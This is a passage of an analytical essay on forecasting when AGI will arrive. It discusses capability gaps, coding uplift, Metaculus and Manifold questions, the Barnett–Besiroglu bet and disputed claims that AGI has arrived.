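A system with full marks on the other nine abilities and none for memory storage scores 90%, so passing the 95% threshold requires more than half of the memory points. Khoja's 50% estimate for 2028 therefore implies at least a 50% chance of a memory breakthrough by then. If the other gaps had an 80% chance of closing in time, independent of memory, the chance of a breakthrough would have to be about 63%.

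The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, the remaining 38 points would take until about September 2028, which is close to Khoja's median. But this projection assumes steady progress in the total, and ten of the 43 points needed for a perfect score are for an ability on which both models scored zero.

In a later note on the Khoja and Hiscott essay, Khoja repeated both probabilities and said that newer models had made him more confident in them. The two probabilities together imply that if no model has passed 95% by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance that one will in the following two years.

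Others doubt that ordinary engineering will be enough. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It argues that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that nobody can predict how long basic research will take. The claim of no progress is hard to defend after ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra learned hidden games in fewer moves than the median person. The point about prediction is stronger, because nobody has a trend line for a discovery. A gap that needs a discovery should therefore get a much wider range of dates than a gap that shrinks a little with every model. Continual learning is on both lists as a problem that needs new research.

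### Gaps that nobody listed

Any list of gaps can be incomplete, and forecasters have allowed for this in several ways. The simplest is to add a row for anything unlisted. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, that row makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's.

Another way is to adjust the final answer. Lifland moved his 2025 forecast from the model's December 2028 to 2030 because of unknown difficulties, and wrote in August 2026 that 2030 looked more accurate. In the same AI Futures Project update, Brendan Halstead thought the new model's probabilities of an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were overconfident, and he lowered them to 60% and 80%. The first reduction is equivalent to a one-in-seven chance that something missing from the model delays an automated coder that would otherwise have arrived by January 2030.

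Adding time to a forecast can make it less accurate. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, Lifland's original forecast of December 2028 was already too late, and his adjustment increased the error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But those forecasts concerned things that people could already name and measure, whereas an unlisted gap shows up later, when a system passes every test and still can't do the job.

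Closing a gap can also reveal another one. Suppose each closed gap has a one-in-three chance of exposing a new gap of the same size. Three listed gaps then become 4.5 on average, and the expected wait grows by half if they close one after another. ARC Prize has found a new gap every time AI approached the top of one of its tests. But its designers search for failures, so their record overstates the chance of exposing a gap that would hold up someone who only wants an AI to do office work.

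Some listed gaps may never need to close. Zinner (2026) argues in *The Order We Assumed* that a more capable system may solve a problem while skipping some of the abilities that forecasters treat as steps in a fixed order. GPT-5.6 Sol proved a famous conjecture in graph theory before it could handle most of ARC's games, so the proof evidently didn't require skill at the games. If each of three gaps has an independent 20% chance of not needing to close, there is about an even chance that at least one won't need to. Whether that brings AGI closer depends on the definition, since the ten-ability inventory requires every ability, even those an AI can manage without.

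Forecasters can reduce the number of unlisted gaps by consulting people who didn't write the list. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop. It identified eight limitations of current AI and described what evidence would show progress on each. Describing the evidence before the results come in makes it harder to explain away a failure or to decide afterwards that a success didn't count.

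The method that depends least on a complete list of gaps is to measure how useful AI already is at the job in question. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Anything that holds the engineers back lowers this number, even if nobody has identified it. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so his assumptions imply an automated coder in May 2028.

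The uplift is hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 put it at 4 on average, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, a result METR itself thought was too low. With the same doubling time and target, a starting value of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

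## AGI defined by a list of test scores

Forecasters can also define AGI as any AI that achieves every test result on a list set in advance, and forecast when that will happen instead of estimating individual gaps. Outsiders can then check the outcome without first agreeing on what AGI means.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The best-known lists come from two Metaculus questions, each with about 1,800 forecasters. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) concerns a weak form of AGI and lists tasks that should all be easy for a typical college-educated person. The second question concerns a stronger form and lists tasks that at least some people can do. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves its wording.

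| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try hard to unmask the AI |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
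| Mathematics or programming | a score at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people |

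A single system has to do everything on a list. For the weaker question, it should also be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress while it plays a game. A developer therefore can't qualify by packaging four specialized programs together.

Both questions were still open in October 2026. Their median dates have moved a good deal:

| Forecast made | Weaker question | Stronger question |
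|---|---|---|
| early 2025 | 2026 | mid-2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

During 2025 both dates moved later. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for the stronger question moved 31 months earlier, while the median for the weaker one moved only six weeks earlier. A date two years away has less room to move, but forecasters had evidently become much more optimistic about AI in general without expecting the weaker list to be complete much sooner.

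The July figures from Metaculus span wide ranges. The middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stronger question, and from 23 September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker one. The September date has passed, and the weaker question has not resolved.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria as the stronger question. In April 2026 it had 23 traders and showed an expected date of 2036. This date differs from Metaculus's partly because Manifold shows the mean, which a small chance of a very late date pulls upward, while Metaculus shows the median.

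### The last criterion sets the date

If a definition of AGI requires AI to meet every criterion on a list, the definition is met when AI meets the last one, just as gaps that close in parallel are all closed only when the slowest one closes. If the criteria are independent, the chance that AI has met them all by a given time is again the product of the separate chances.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that by the end of 2028 AI has a 95% chance of meeting each of the stronger question's two written-test criteria, an 80% chance of passing the long Turing test, and a 50% chance of building the model car. The chance of all four is 36%. Learning that AI had already passed both written tests would raise it only to 40%, while learning that a robot had built the car would raise it to 72%.

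The weaker question has been in this position for some time. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of its four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only Montezuma's Revenge. His count is slightly generous, because GPT-3 scored 88% on the original schemas, just under the threshold, and he credited three different models. Newer models can very probably do all three, but someone would have to show that a single system can.

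Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps in an underground pyramid. Points come only after long sequences of correct moves, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no guidance from its score. *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017) asked Metaculus users for a date, and their last estimate was June 2019. Specialized programs reached human scores at about that time, but they took far more than 100 hours of play to do so and couldn't hold a conversation.

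Forecasters have pushed back their estimates of when AI will learn faster. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes. In December 2024, the median forecast was July 2025, but by November 2025 it had moved to April 2026.

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025. One trader there bet against it because of this game and the requirement for a unified system. The 2025 essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the Metaculus question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and still open only because of the game.

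GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games suggests that a current model could meet the last criterion. But Metaculus requires a public demonstration, and companies have little to gain from having a model explore 24 rooms of a forty-year-old game under these rules. The SAT criterion, which allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, is also hard to verify because AI companies seldom disclose what they train on. The forecasters are therefore predicting both what AI can do and what companies will choose to test and disclose.

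Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage dealt with this problem in their own bet on ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027. Under the rules Marcus published, judges should ask whether a task is feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work, so a task doesn't fail just because nobody has tried it. Marcus and Brundage also excluded robotics, and they regard eight successes out of ten as strong evidence of generality, so one or two awkward tasks can't prevent that conclusion.

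For the stronger Metaculus question, assembling the model car is likely to be the last requirement met, because it involves the kind of handling of objects that Moravec found hard to automate. APPS could also delay a positive resolution, because developers rarely run their best models on it now, and if some of its answers are wrong, even a perfect programmer might score below 90%.

### The bet by Barnett and Besiroglu

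The AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu put money on a list in April 2022. They were replying to a forum post that gave a better than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, named seven thresholds and bet that AI would pass no more than one of them by the deadline. Barnett later reviewed each threshold:

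| Threshold | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| over 80% in every MMLU subject | the trend pointed to 90% within a few years, and guessing alone earns 25% |
| a training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | the existing growth in computation would get there in time |
| over 90% on MATH without a calculator | about 80% of the problems are routine |
| over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS | incorrect programs can pass its tests |
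| a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | people may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| a robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably at nearly human speed | still a good test |
| fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | most people drive well over that distance in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett's $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against his $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett thought he would probably lose the later bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

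Two successes were enough to beat Barnett and Besiroglu, so the date depended on the second-easiest threshold. If AI had an independent 25% chance of passing each of the seven thresholds, it would have a 56% chance of passing at least two but only a 1 in 16,384 chance of passing them all. In practice, an AI that passes one threshold is more likely to pass the others, which narrows the gap, but a list still gives very different dates depending on how many items it requires.

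Barnett and Besiroglu soon gave up the bet. After Minerva's MATH result in mid-2022, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he doubted that the model had passed 80% in every MMLU subject. Besiroglu conceded that December. Both conceded because of the trend in AI progress, before every condition on the list had been met. By 2025 AI had passed the exam and mathematics thresholds but had not met the dishwashing robot and driving record conditions.

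Barnett attributed his loss more to his own mistakes than to AI progress. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives his two reasons: his timelines had been too long, and he had not noticed that past trends already implied he would lose. He had also relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and read the problems only after offering the bet. He then found that an online calculator could solve many of them, and learned that the best score before Minerva came from a version of GPT-2, which was a small model even then.

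Some critics on the forum had argued from the start that people who expect AI to upend the economy or destroy the world have little use for money that arrives afterwards, so their refusal to bet is weak evidence of what they believe. Others pointed out that someone who gives a 30% chance to dangerous AI need not accept a bet at even odds. Barnett replied that his thresholds fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider the thresholds much more likely to be met than AGI itself.

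A reader later argued that Barnett should accept short timelines because he had lost a test of them, but Barnett declined. In 2023 his median for AI that could score very highly on college exams was 2025, and his median for AI that would radically transform human life was 2047, down from about 2070. He had moved both dates earlier but still put them 22 years apart, partly because regulation or war could cause long delays.

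### From a solved benchmark to the ability

Barnett's 22 years is one person's estimate of the lag between good test scores and the change they are supposed to signal. In a series of markets on Manifold, traders estimate such lags directly. The creator named the series "Benchmark Gap", meaning a length of time rather than a difference between human and AI scores.

Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #1* (2022) is a prediction market on the time between a language model reaching expert human scores on all the major language benchmarks of October 2022 and an AI reaching human-level skill in reading and writing. That skill includes holding pleasant conversations and writing literature reviews, undergraduate essays that would pass, and novels that do as well with critics and buyers as human-written ones, all in the ten most common languages on the internet. Traders expected a gap of 4.3 years.

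The endpoint of Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* is harder to reach. It measures the time from when a single model solves the leading software-engineering benchmarks of 2025 to when companies no longer hire people to do the core work of software engineering. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #2* concerns video games, and *Benchmark Gap #5* concerns office work with data.

| Solved benchmarks | Real ability or use | Price | Date of price | Traders |
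|---|---|---|---|---|
| major language benchmarks | human-level reading and writing | 4.3 years | April 2026 | about 11 |
| learning as fast as people on Atari, Minecraft, chess, Go and StarCraft II | the same on nearly all big-budget video games | 1.6 years | April 2026 | about 7 |
| competitive programming | entry-level AI programmers in industry | 78% within two years | April 2026 | – |
| three mathematics benchmarks | AI as first or co-first author of a published mathematics paper | 37 months | July 2025 | – |
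| the same three | AI in entry-level data jobs | 67% within two years | April 2026 | about 8 |
| software-engineering benchmarks | companies stop hiring people to write software | 8.1 years | April 2026 | about 5 |

These prices are closer to a few people's guesses than to a market forecast. Traders had bet only about 70 units of play money on the software market, and Manifold gives every new user 1,000, so one newcomer could have set the price. Models improved a great deal between July 2025 and April 2026, but the figure for language skill was 4.3 years on both dates, probably because nobody was trading. Bets can stay tied up until 2040 or 2050, which gives people little reason to correct a bad price.

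The 8.1-year figure for software is also less exact than it looks. Traders gave a 45% chance to a lag of more than ten years, and the published average is consistent with counting every such lag as about 12 years. If those lags averaged 20 years instead, the expected lag would be about 11.5 years.

None of the markets with an April 2026 price had resolved by then. For some, it is hard to tell whether their timed period has begun, because researchers stop running old benchmarks once newer ones replace them. A model that would get expert scores on every language test of 2022 may never be tested on all of them.

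The endpoints also mix the time AI needs to acquire an ability with the time people need to make use of it. The market on data jobs resolves soon after the ability arrives because it allows people and AI to work side by side, while the software market can't resolve until a whole profession ends.

In a study that Ars Technica covered in October 2026, coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Better benchmark scores wouldn't remove that delay unless companies also trusted the code enough to review less of it. The software market's 8.1 years is at most an upper estimate of how long the ability alone will take.

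### Whether people accept the result

Even a clear threshold can be hard to judge. In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra decided that AI had proved her prediction about papers in top mathematics journals wrong. When she scored the prediction for Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the result less clear than she had assumed.

Traders also doubt that passing every test on a list will settle whether a system is AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that the market's creator won't feel comfortable calling the system that resolves the stronger question AGI. Only seven people traded, and the outcome depends on one person's opinion, but their doubt is reasonable because a robot that assembles one model car in a single demonstration might be useless in a kitchen.

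Company leaders have announced AGI without using a list of test scores. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said at the model's release that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compares Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the years, and notes that nobody has evaluated the model on some of the abilities those tests cover.

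Three of the five lists of AGI criteria or related thresholds considered so far are still unresolved: the two on Metaculus and the one by Marcus and Brundage. Forrester concluded that its own list had been met, but it was also the judge. Barnett and Besiroglu paid the bet on theirs, although Barnett still didn't expect the kind of AI he had in mind until 2047.
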